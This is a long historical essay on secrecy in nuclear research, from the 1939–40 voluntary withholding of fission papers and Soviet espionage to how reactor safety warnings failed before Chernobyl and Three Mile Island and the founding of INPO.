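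In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured carbon's neutron absorption cross-section as 7.5 millibarns, with an uncertainty of 1. A colleague had calculated that a reactor couldn't work above 7.8. Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly usable, and the Germans put their effort into heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart argued that if Columbia had published its value for carbon, the Germans might have taken a different path, and the war might conceivably have gone differently.

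Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reexamined the German reports and simulated Bothe's experiment with modern data. They found that both sides had used the same wrong figure for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which made Bothe's absorption values about 20% too high. But his graphite was also poor. Its corrected absorption cross section is 7.7 millibarns, compared with 5.5 for the most absorbent American graphite they list and 4.1 for the grade produced for Fermi's first reactor, which ran in December 1942. The value for pure carbon is about 3.2. Most of the excess in Bothe's sample came from boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly even in tiny amounts.

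Fermi's value of 3.0 was nearly correct for pure carbon, but he had measured ordinary commercial graphite, and Park and colleagues think errors in his method produced the low value. Publishing it would still have given the Germans a useful hint, because a physicist who trusted the number would have asked what was wrong with the German graphite.

In April 1941 a German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen, raised that question anyway when he reported boron in the same kind of graphite that Bothe had used. Bothe apparently never learned of this directly, possibly because the German army distributed reports on a need-to-know basis. If so, German secrecy did at least as much as American secrecy to keep him from seeing his mistake. At Columbia, where Fermi had also found less boron than expected in the ash of burned graphite, Szilard could write to the manufacturer within weeks to suggest that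 some of the boron was escaping as vapor. The manufacturer's physicist disagreed, for much the same reason that Bothe had dismissed boron, but the two were at least discussing the problem.

By February 1942 the German army knew about the boron but still rejected carbon, because its reviewers thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Graphite is made from coke, and Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was desperately short of coke for steel. The Americans solved the same problem largely by luck, when a Pennsylvania company found an unusually pure coke nearby, and then by giving graphite the highest priority in war production. After its defeat outside Moscow, the German army faced a long war and considered uranium work justified only if results were certain in the foreseeable future, so it handed the project to a civilian ministry.

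This evidence is strong for 1942 but weaker for the summer of 1940. The army had not yet demanded quick results then, and a published value of 3.0 would have exactly matched Werner Heisenberg's prediction for the German project. The army might then have looked for cleaner coke before its shortages grew worse, though nobody has shown that it would have found any. Katja Grace studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New report*, she concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

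Withholding the value was still sensible. Nobody at Columbia knew how little good coke the Germans had, and the delay did the Allies little harm because the people who needed the value already had it. Turner's paper on plutonium may have been more important to withhold, since it described a whole route to a bomb rather than a single measurement. Weart thinks it could have given the Germans an essential clue, though that too is a guess about what they would have done with it.

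### What an empty journal reveals

In January 1939 Szilard heard of a telegram from Paris that described Joliot's experiments as secret, and guessed from the secrecy that Joliot was working on fission. He was right, although it isn't clear what the telegram was about. By the end of that year American physicists could also see that Germany seemed to be restricting articles on fission.

The most famous inference of this kind was Georgy Flerov's. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without a neutron hitting them. In 1942, as a lieutenant in the Red Army, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin urging him to resume research and build a bomb. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*,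 a short biography, the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after spies confirmed that the Western project existed.

By withholding enabling knowledge, the American physicists had given away activity information. Flerov learned nothing about graphite or plutonium, but he did learn that experts thought the subject worth hiding. *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011), a blog post by a computer security researcher, calls this arguably the crucial factor in the Soviet decision to proceed.

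That probably gives Flerov too much credit. *Bomb geographies* notes that Soviet intelligence had learned of the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. An archive's summary of a letter by Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, attributes Stalin's first small program, begun in late 1942 or early 1943, to intelligence reports and pressure from Soviet scientists, of whom Flerov was one. Soviet scientists could also find grounds for a bomb project in published Western research, as well as in the absence of such papers a year later. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* had proposed military work on atomic energy, citing recent research papers, most of them from abroad.

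Breit's committee could have done little about this, because fission papers would have largely disappeared from the journals even without censorship. The harmless papers it let through may have provided some cover, but war work soon absorbed most American physicists, and according to the Smyth Report, the committee almost stopped receiving papers.

### Why the agreement held in 1940

Some conditions favored restraint in both years. In early 1939 only two groups, at Columbia and in Paris, were doing the experiment that Szilard most wanted to keep quiet. Tate's *Physical Review* received nearly every important American physics paper, so one cooperative editor could watch most of the field. Many of the campaigners were refugees who knew each other well and feared the same enemy.

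The main change was the war. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but now "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". German troops were then pursuing the remains of the French army. Breit could also write to editors as a member of an established scientific council, whereas Szilard in 1939 had neither a job nor the standing to speak for American physics.

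Breit also did not have to persuade Joliot, whose laboratory had caused the first agreement to fail, because French scientists had stopped publishing on fission when their country went to war. No important laboratory refused to take part in the second attempt, so it did not show how to deal with a refusal.

This weakness gets worse as a field grows. Suppose each laboratory has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the others. Five laboratories would all keep it 59% of the time, but all twenty in a larger field would keep it only 12% of the time. In practice, laboratories influence each other's decisions. In 1939 this made things worse, because Joliot's refusal led Pegram to release the Columbia papers as well. But one group's promise can also encourage others. British physicists had promised to cooperate partly because the Americans said they were ready to, and a promise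 from Joliot might have held the group together for a while.

Wellerstein describes a gradual change between 1939 and 1943 from individual self-censorship to review by the journals, then secrecy run by civilian officials, and finally military secrecy. The people who set up the early stages expected them to be temporary, and even the army's planners thought that most of the secrecy would end soon after the war.

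## Classifying a whole field: nuclear weapons after 1942

When the US Army took over work on the bomb in June 1942, civilian scientists had already built most of the project's secrecy system. Two years earlier, the leaders of the National Defense Research Committee, which organized weapons research, had to convince skeptical officers that academics could keep quiet. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, they made chief investigators sign secrecy pledges and had the armed services vet key employees. They also adopted *compartmentalization*, a rule that each person would receive only the classified information his task required. The committee's secretary later concluded that such a rigid rule had been unnecessary, although it had probably made the services more willing to share their secrets.

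General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, very strictly enforced the rule that even workers with a *clearance*, the government's permission to see classified information, could learn only what their jobs required. The Chicago laboratory and Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had to follow elaborate protocols to exchange results. The policy significantly delayed the work at least once and allegedly almost caused a nuclear accident at a uranium plant.

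After the war, Congress had to decide how much of this system to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. But legislators struggled to separate the two, and early in 1946 they learned of Soviet spying on atomic research. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead restricted all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing *fissile material* (the uranium or plutonium that explodes in them), and on using that material for power.

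The Act calls this information *Restricted Data*. It is "born classified", meaning that it is restricted from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it, even if a private citizen works it out alone. Someone without a clearance may legally have the idea but may not share it with anyone unauthorized, and the government might not let them keep their own notes.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept this principle but made it easier to release information. Officials could now declassify data that posed no "undue risk" to security, and they had to keep looking for data to release. Congress wanted companies to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. Congress had assumed in 1946 that helping a country build reactors meant helping it build bombs, but it now accepted that risk and relied on *safeguards*,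 which are checks against diverting reactor material to weapons.

Officials usually enforced the law by asking people to comply. In March 1950, Scientific American cut several sentences from physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 printed copies at officials' request. In the 1960s, four companies gave up private research on a method of enriching uranium. The government did not sue a publisher until 1979.

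### What Soviet spies passed on

Secrecy did not keep Soviet spies out of the bomb project. Ord (2022) cites a Soviet estimate that spies delivered about 10,000 typed pages (*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). Most of the spies acted out of political conviction. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, worked on the British project and then at Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he offered his services. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, he told the Soviets that he did not want their country to face blackmail at a peace conference. Compartmentalization limits what a spy can learn outside his own work, but Fuchs's job gave him legitimate access to some of the most important secrets.

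Some secrets lasted longer than others. The British report of July 1941, which concluded that a bomb was feasible, stayed secret for about two months before John Cairncross, a British official, gave the Soviets a summary. The Soviets may have seen its contents slightly before most American bomb scientists did, because Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, had filed his copy without showing it to the scientists. The idea of making a bomb from plutonium reached Moscow in March 1943, nearly three years after Louis Turner agreed to withhold his paper on it. By Ord's account, German physicists had worked out the idea themselves in July 1940. By October 1945, three months after the first test of a plutonium bomb, Fuchs had handed over a very detailed account of its design.

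Soviet leaders were slow to act on the intelligence they had. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway explained that they did nothing with the British report at first. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled Soviet intelligence, suspected a trick. The small project that Stalin approved in September 1942 still employed only about 1,000 people early in 1945. He made the bomb his government's highest priority on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. By using the bomb, the Americans had revealed that one would work, a fact Ord counts among the most important secrets because it told governments that a huge investment would pay off.

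### The Smyth Report

On August 12, 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the American government published an official account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Groves had commissioned it because thousands of people would soon leave the project and start talking. A published account would show them what they could discuss, and the government could prosecute anyone who went further. Officials also expected the Soviets to learn most of the contents anyway. Smyth's own reason, as quoted by the University of Utah library, was that citizens "must be informed if they are to discharge their responsibilities wisely". He later recalled that President Truman made the final decision.

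The book described how the project had separated uranium, built reactors and made plutonium, but omitted key facts about the bomb itself. Ord thinks it was of relatively little use to the Soviets, since their spies had already reported much of it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who thinks it served as a checklist of problems and as a textbook for thousands of engineers. Gordin's argument is stronger because few Soviet engineers saw the spies' reports. Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, could give everyone the published book, but he had to hide where his secret information came from. According to Holloway, colleagues put some of what he knew down to his remarkable intuition.

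The first version also mistakenly included a sentence about a problem in running reactors, and the editors deleted it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and the deletion showed them that the problem was important.

### The Soviet test and the time espionage saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, earlier than almost every American forecaster had expected. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, found that people with more access to secret information tended to make worse forecasts. Groves, who knew more than anyone, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. Bethe and fellow physicist Frederick Seitz publicly estimated in 1946 that it would take about five years, which meant 1951. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

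Groves was right that a shortage of uranium and a ruined economy would hold the Soviets back, but he underestimated how ruthlessly Stalin could direct the economy toward one goal. Gordin adds that none of these forecasts explicitly allowed for Soviet spying. Even Groves, who knew more about the spying than the other forecasters, apparently did not account for it.

Ord reports that historians often estimate the time saved by espionage at one to two years. Richard Rhodes, who wrote a history of the Soviet project, favors two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in 1943 rather than in August 1945. The Federation of American Scientists also cites estimates of about two years. If so, the Soviets would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951 without spies, and Bethe and Seitz would have been about right. These figures are guesses, but they agree with Holloway's judgment that Soviet physicists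 could have built a bomb without the intelligence, only more slowly.

Perfect secrecy would therefore have stretched a four-year American monopoly to five or six years. The extra time could have been important, since the Korean War began only ten months after the Soviet test. But the delay would still have been short, because the Soviet Union had excellent physicists and a government willing to make almost any sacrifice to build a bomb.

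### Could outsiders design a bomb?

By the early 1960s American officials worried that smaller countries might build nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only public sources. The bomb had to be powerful enough to have "a significant effect" on a small nation's foreign relations. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb.

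The rules show how hard it is to imitate an outsider inside a weapons laboratory. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists could use the laboratory's computers for calculations but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, in case a facial expression gave them a hint. They also needed clearances, because whatever they designed from library books would immediately be Restricted Data.

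They finished in the spring of 1967. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, told them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. Many people have since cited the experiment as proof that no secret remained.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, objected that the released report does not show the design would have worked. Censors had removed most of the evaluation. In what remains, Livermore's reviewers wrote that their own calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' figures and that confidence in the expected explosive power seemed unwarranted. The National Security Archive later published records showing that Livermore described the experiment as a success in briefings to officials. The calculations remain secret, so Wellerstein's doubt about the size of the explosion has not been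 resolved.

Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. These three were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates, and they had two decades of published research to draw on. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible. The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about basic bomb design could no longer stop a capable government. It is weaker evidence about a terrorist group, and it did not require the three to build anything.

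In 1979 the government tried to protect a more difficult secret, the workings of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article about it for the Wisconsin magazine The Progressive, using what he said were public sources. The editors wanted to show that secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security. Government lawyers replied that some of the information in the article had never been published, and that even public facts could be dangerous when combined.

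In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren barred *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*). He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because making a hydrogen bomb also takes advanced industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends. His main argument was about a "disparity of risk". A mistaken ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, which could later be repaired, but a mistaken ruling against the government might lead to nuclear war. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

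The order held for about six months. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts that physicists at another government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*, a Madison newspaper published that letter in September, and the Justice Department dropped the case the next day. The Progressive printed Morland's article in November.

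Warren's reasoning about risk is sensible if an injunction can keep information secret. In this case, the lawsuit drew attention to the article and showed readers that the government considered it accurate enough to try to block, which gave others a reason to look for the same facts. Still, the basic secret had stayed out of general circulation for more than 25 years after the first American test of a hydrogen bomb, far longer than it took Soviet spies to get the design of the first atomic bomb.

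### Controlling the material

Many people who study nuclear weapons think that controlling fissile material has done more to limit their spread than controlling ideas. The Manhattan Project's budget supports this. By Ord's figures, about 80% of the money went to the two sites that produced uranium and plutonium, and only 4% to Los Alamos. The designers in the Nth Country report could find the physics in a library, but the report identified plutonium production as the main expense for a small country.

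In August 1945 the Soviets did not know where they would get enough uranium for their project. Groves had secretly organized the purchase of uranium around the world, and Gordin estimates that he controlled 97% of the known supply. That year the Soviets had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov said that this saved them a year in building their first experimental reactor. By the lower estimate, all their spying saved them about the same amount of time. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or searching for uranium.

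But Groves's monopoly on uranium couldn't last, because uranium is fairly common once people look for it. Espionage also weakened the monopoly, because the stolen plutonium design helped the Soviets get around their shortage of good ore. Their poor ore was good enough for making plutonium, whereas enriching uranium from it would have been slower and more expensive. A failure to control either ideas or materials therefore made control of the other less effective.

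Inspection seemed promising because a large plant is much harder for a state to hide than a formula. *Liminal 1946* (2013) describes a 1946 American plan for international control that relied on physical control of materials rather than secrecy. That April, senators added a secrecy provision, the Restricted Data clause, to McMahon's bill. The bill became law after the clause was added, but the international negotiations failed.

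Inspection became widespread only after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but even today there are only nine. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that inspections worked, since many countries had allies to protect them or never wanted a bomb. Inspectors can also miss things. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons program while international inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared. Still, nuclear material is easier to monitor than ideas, because inspectors can count it but have no way to count the people who know an idea.

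### Racing against rivals nobody could see

The Manhattan Project began largely as a race against Germany. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) notes that the main purpose of the project's secrecy was to keep the Germans from finding out about it. But Germany had in effect decided in 1942 not to build a bomb, and Holloway cites an estimate that its whole nuclear project employed about 1,000 people. The United States made its major commitment in September 1942, and over the next three years spent more than 100 times as much as in the previous three. Ord finds it surprising that the Americans and British spied so little on the German project until after the Allied landings in France in 1944.

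Better information about the German project might not have stopped the Americans, because Germany could have revived it, and Groves's teams kept working even after Germany surrendered. The Allies' secrecy about their own activity may have prevented the race that their leaders thought they were already in. When captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima on the radio, Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. If he and his government had learned in 1942 that the Americans were building enormous plants, they might have tried much harder, though nobody can know how Germany would have responded.

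The supposed missile gap of 1960 is a clearer case of harm from secrecy. Soviet secrecy made the fear of a gap plausible, and the American evidence against it was also secret. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had far fewer long-range missiles than Americans had feared. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly for other reasons.

When nobody can check an estimate, organizations can choose the one that suits them. Gordin found that the US military did this in the late 1940s. The Air Force predicted an early Soviet bomb, which would make its bombers more important, and the Navy predicted a later one. The country being watched may also mislead deliberately. In 1947, nearly two years before the first Soviet test, the Soviet foreign minister hinted that his country already knew the secret of the bomb. Gordin thinks such claims served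 to deter an American attack.

### Bohr's open world

Bohr had proposed a way to avoid such races before the first bomb existed. In 1944 he urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the project before anyone used the bomb, and to seek a joint arrangement with them. Ord says Bohr persuaded Roosevelt, but Churchill rejected the idea outright. In an open letter two weeks before the Korean War began in 1950, Bohr argued that countries could trust one another only if each could see what the others were doing.

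Holloway started his research on the Soviet bomb sharing Bohr's view but later gave it up. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans told him, and might have taken an announcement as a threat. Stalin already had much of the information that Bohr wanted to offer. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which summarizes Holloway's book, Fuchs had told Moscow that the United States had only a handful of bombs after the war. Stalin still raced to build his own and took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe.

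This counts against the hope that information alone would calm Stalin, but it does not fully test Bohr's proposal, which called for openness on both sides. Stalin had stolen the information, so it gave him no reason to trust the Americans, and they learned little about his project in return.

The weaker side also has the most to lose from mutual openness. The Soviets said nothing after their 1949 test because they feared that the United States might attack before they had built up a stockpile. Bohr was asking them to reveal the weakness they most wanted to hide. An inspection agreement would have had to protect them while they built that stockpile, and neither government was offering this.

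Holloway still supports a more modest version of the idea. He thinks Truman should have told Stalin when they met at Potsdam in July 1945 that both countries were working on the bomb and needed to discuss how to handle it after the war. Truman could have said this without sharing any designs. The committee advising him on the bomb had recommended something similar, but he mentioned only a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and the two governments held no substantive talks about the bomb until June 1946.

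## Passing on warnings: reactor and plant accidents

The Manhattan Project's compartmentalization also kept safety information from its workers. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the project was building large plants to separate U-235 from ordinary uranium. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that senior people there knew they were separating uranium but not exactly how a bomb would work, and that the people under them didn't know what they were doing at all.

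Staff at Oak Ridge learned of the danger almost by chance. They kept mismeasuring the U-235 content of their samples, and Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, insisted on going there to find out why. He saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution through the plant and asked if they would handle purified uranium the same way. They saw no reason not to. "Won't it explode?" he asked. The army took the staff's alarm as proof that it should never have let any information reach them.

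Segrè was worried about a *criticality accident*, in which too much fissile material comes together and starts a chain reaction. The radiation can kill people nearby even when the reaction is far too weak to work as a bomb. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and thought the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. They had not been told that water slows neutrons and makes them much more likely to split uranium, so a far smaller amount is dangerous when dissolved in water.

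Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had two groups calculate how much uranium the plant could safely keep together. The physicist who was going to present the results caught pneumonia in April 1944, so Feynman went instead. He found more hazards than Segrè had, including boxes stacked on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to give the staff rules without explaining neutrons. Feynman answered that people couldn't obey such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were given the explanation. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and let him explain.

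Oak Ridge then set up small groups to do their own calculations, and engineers began redesigning the plants so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. When Feynman returned to check the new design, he couldn't read the blueprints. He pointed at a symbol to find out whether it was a valve, and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found that he had, by luck, pointed to a real fault, which they could recognize because they now knew what to look for.

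Feynman liked stories in which he came out ahead. Wellerstein (2014), in *Feynman and the Bomb*, checked this one against the historian Peter Galison's study of the wartime documents, which shows that the work was longer and less glamorous than in Feynman's telling. Feynman advised Oak Ridge on storage until September 1945, using approximate methods and adding safety margins to cover possible errors. No one can test his belief that the plant would otherwise have blown up. But Segrè saw the problem while Oak Ridge still had only tiny amounts of U-235, so there was time to fix it.

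### Mayak and Windscale

After the war, governments also hid accidents from the people living near their plants. On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, after its cooling failed. A regional newspaper explained the glow in the sky as the northern lights. Over the next two years the authorities moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area, many of them after they had stayed there for months. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989.

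Western officials helped keep the accident quiet. The CIA had reports of it within a few years but did not publish them. When Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story rubbish. The CIA released some of its documents the next year, after an antinuclear group requested them. Critics suspected the agency of protecting the American nuclear industry, though it may only have been protecting its sources. Either way, Americans who lived near similar waste tanks had no reason to ask whether those tanks could explode too.

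Eleven days after the Mayak explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale, a plutonium plant in northwest England. The British government told the public about the fire and banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. William Penney, who had led the design of the British bomb, finished an inquiry into the fire within weeks. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report and published a summary. He was trying to persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets with Britain again, and feared the report would help members of Congress who opposed this. The full report became public in 1988.

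The British concealment did much less harm than the Soviet concealment at Mayak, because people near Windscale learned that the milk was dangerous and engineers inside the program could act on Penney's findings. Soviet officials did not tell the villagers around Mayak what they needed to know to protect themselves.

### Leningrad and Chernobyl

In 1975 Soviet officials hid the causes of an accident from people who ran the same kind of reactor, the *RBMK*. An RBMK is a huge stack of graphite with water-cooled fuel inside. The accident happened on November 30 at the first RBMK, at Leningrad, and released radioactivity.

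Much of what outsiders know about the warnings before the Chernobyl disaster comes from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revised their first report and reprinted an investigation by a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg. The commission explained that water in an RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, absorbs some of the neutrons. When the water boils, more neutrons are left to split uranium, so the power can rise and boil still more water. Measurements begun at the Leningrad plant in 1973 had shown that this effect grew stronger as the fuel aged.

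In May 1976 the ministry that designed the RBMK reactors set up a group to look at their safety. The group called for a faster emergency shutdown and more study of what would happen if the water boiled. Shteynberg's commission took this to mean that the group's members knew the design was to blame. But officials attributed the accident to a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel, and nobody told the people in charge of operating the reactors the real causes.

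The way the industry was organized made this easy. One ministry designed the reactors and another ran them. Until 1984, the committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the design ministry. A warning about the design therefore had to come from the organization it would embarrass most, which made the fault a good example of Kantrowitz's cherished errors.

The next warning got further. In late 1983, physicists were starting up two new RBMKs, at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl in Ukraine. They found that the control rods, which are supposed to stop the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons, could briefly speed it up. Each rod had a length of graphite below the absorbing part, with water below the graphite when the rod was fully raised. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction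 there sped up before the absorber arrived. The Chernobyl reactor was Unit 4, which exploded less than two and a half years later.

The physicists proposed redesigning the rods and, in the meantime, limiting how many operators could raise completely. The chief designer passed the finding to the other RBMK plants and said he would correct the design. He didn't, and the plants never adopted the limits. Shteynberg's commission found that the limit the chief designer recommended, 150 fully raised rods, would still have allowed a dangerous arrangement. According to the IAEA advisers, many people apparently thought the conditions in which the fault mattered would never occur.

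Almost exactly these conditions occurred during a test on April 26, 1986. The operators had raised nearly all the rods to keep the reactor running. They knew they were supposed to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but they thought this was for balancing the power between different parts of it. They did not know that having too few rods in the core also made the steam effect much stronger. The computer that calculated the equivalent number of rods was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. When the rods went in to shut down the reactor, a power surge destroyed it. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods had probably been decisive, though nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

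Better information might not have been enough to save the reactor. The advisers still considered the operators' actions badly misjudged, especially their decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor did not reach the planned power. But an operator who knew that the emergency shutdown could itself raise the power would have had a much stronger reason to stop. New rods would have been safer still, because they would have worked even if the operators made the same mistakes. The designers had known about most of the faults for years, but they announced their remedies, which included doubling the minimum number of rods in the core, within six weeks of the accident.

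Soviet officials continued to withhold safety information after the accident. In August 1986 they told an international meeting in Vienna that the staff had caused it through an extremely unlikely series of violations. They admitted some design flaws, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, but did not mention the rods. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and did not look for another. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, nuclear professionals abroad also endorsed the emphasis on human error, but pointed out how different their own reactors were.

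Outside analysts found the missing fault anyway. Some couldn't reproduce the power surge from the steam effect alone, so they suggested the control rods as another cause. Soviet experts confirmed this in 1987. The analysts' work was close to the outside check that Kantrowitz wanted on secret programs. It came too late to prevent the Chernobyl accident, but it still mattered because other RBMKs were running.

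In 1992 the IAEA's advisers withdrew several accusations against the operators. For example, the Soviet experts had said that the rules forbade running the reactor for long at low power, but no such rule existed. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that even the revised report had some of the physics wrong. He had an interest in clearing his name, but he had been right that the first report blamed the staff for things they were allowed to do.

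### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

In the United States, no secrecy law stopped the people who saw a similar danger from warning plant operators, but the warning still did not reach the operators. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) traced what happened to it. The commission's chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny, had worked in Feynman's group at Los Alamos.

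The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania both had reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox. These reactors keep their water under high pressure so that it doesn't boil. Operators judged the amount of water in the reactor by the level in a tank called the pressurizer, which has a relief valve at the top. If this valve sticks open, water escapes and the pressure falls. Steam then forms elsewhere in the system and can push water up into the tank, so the gauge shows a rising level while the reactor is losing water. An operator who trusts the gauge will turn down the emergency pumps when the reactor needs more water.

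| | Davis-Besse, September 1977 | Three Mile Island, March 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power | 9% | 97% |
| Relief valve | Stuck open | Stuck open |
| Water level in the tank | Rose as pressure fell | Rose as pressure fell |
| Operators' response | Cut back the emergency water | Cut back the emergency water |
| Time until they closed a backup valve | About 20 minutes | More than two hours |
| Result | No serious damage | Severe damage to the core |

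The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core at Three Mile Island would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

At least three people had foreseen this. More than a year before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in an internal memo that the Davis-Besse event could well have damaged the fuel if the reactor had been at full power. In January 1978 an official at the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pointed out that operators were likely to repeat the mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, also analyzed the problem and sent his work to both organizations. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer him. Neither the company nor the NRC told the utilities what operators should do.

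Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, including at Three Mile Island a year earlier, and the company had not told its customers about these failures either. After the earlier failure at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner installed a light in the control room, but it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. On the morning of the accident, the operators saw the light and believed the valve was shut.

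A letter to the utilities might have gone unread. At Three Mile Island, analysts with no nuclear background screened the reports from other plants, and nobody had told them how. The reports sometimes took months to reach the training department and then waited months more for review. The department held one two-hour class a year on what had happened at other plants. Clear instructions from the reactor's maker would probably have had a better chance of being read than another report.

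The Davis-Besse warnings and the 1983 warning about the RBMK's rods failed for much the same reason. Engineers described the hazards and sent their findings to organizations that could have acted, but nobody made sure that any control room changed its procedures. Ending secrecy would have helped after the Leningrad accident, when officials gave a false explanation, but it would have done little for the other warnings.

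Three Mile Island did far less harm than Chernobyl because its reactor had a strong containment building, not because Americans had handled the warnings better. Nearly all the radioactive iodine that left the fuel stayed inside the plant. Chernobyl's reactor had only partial containment. The American system did better *after* the accident. Kemeny's commission obtained the internal memos and published its report in seven months, whereas Soviet citizens waited five years for Shteynberg's.

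Publishing the American findings on Three Mile Island did not prevent the Chernobyl accident. In his foreword to the revised Chernobyl report, the IAEA's director general wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island. One lesson was that somebody must systematically study what goes wrong at other plants.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American utilities gave this job to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes it as an unusual form of self-regulation. The utilities oversee INPO, but they also gave it the authority to press any one of them to change, because they recognized that what one utility does affects them all. Another meltdown at a badly run plant could have closed well-run plants too.

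INPO studies events at members' plants, sends the lessons to the other members, and checks during its visits that they have acted on them. Both countries lacked this check before their accidents. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, a team that includes staff from other plants spends two weeks at each site every two years. The team lists the plant's strengths and weaknesses, and the managers must reply in writing, saying what they will do. They must also face their peers at an annual conference, which puts pressure on those who are doing badly.

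INPO now also monitors plants between visits. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place explained that INPO collects data on everything from single components to a plant's monthly power output. A plant can compare its own reactors with each other, and a company can compare its plants with the rest of the industry, so a manager no longer has to wait for a forwarded memo to learn that a problem is unusual.

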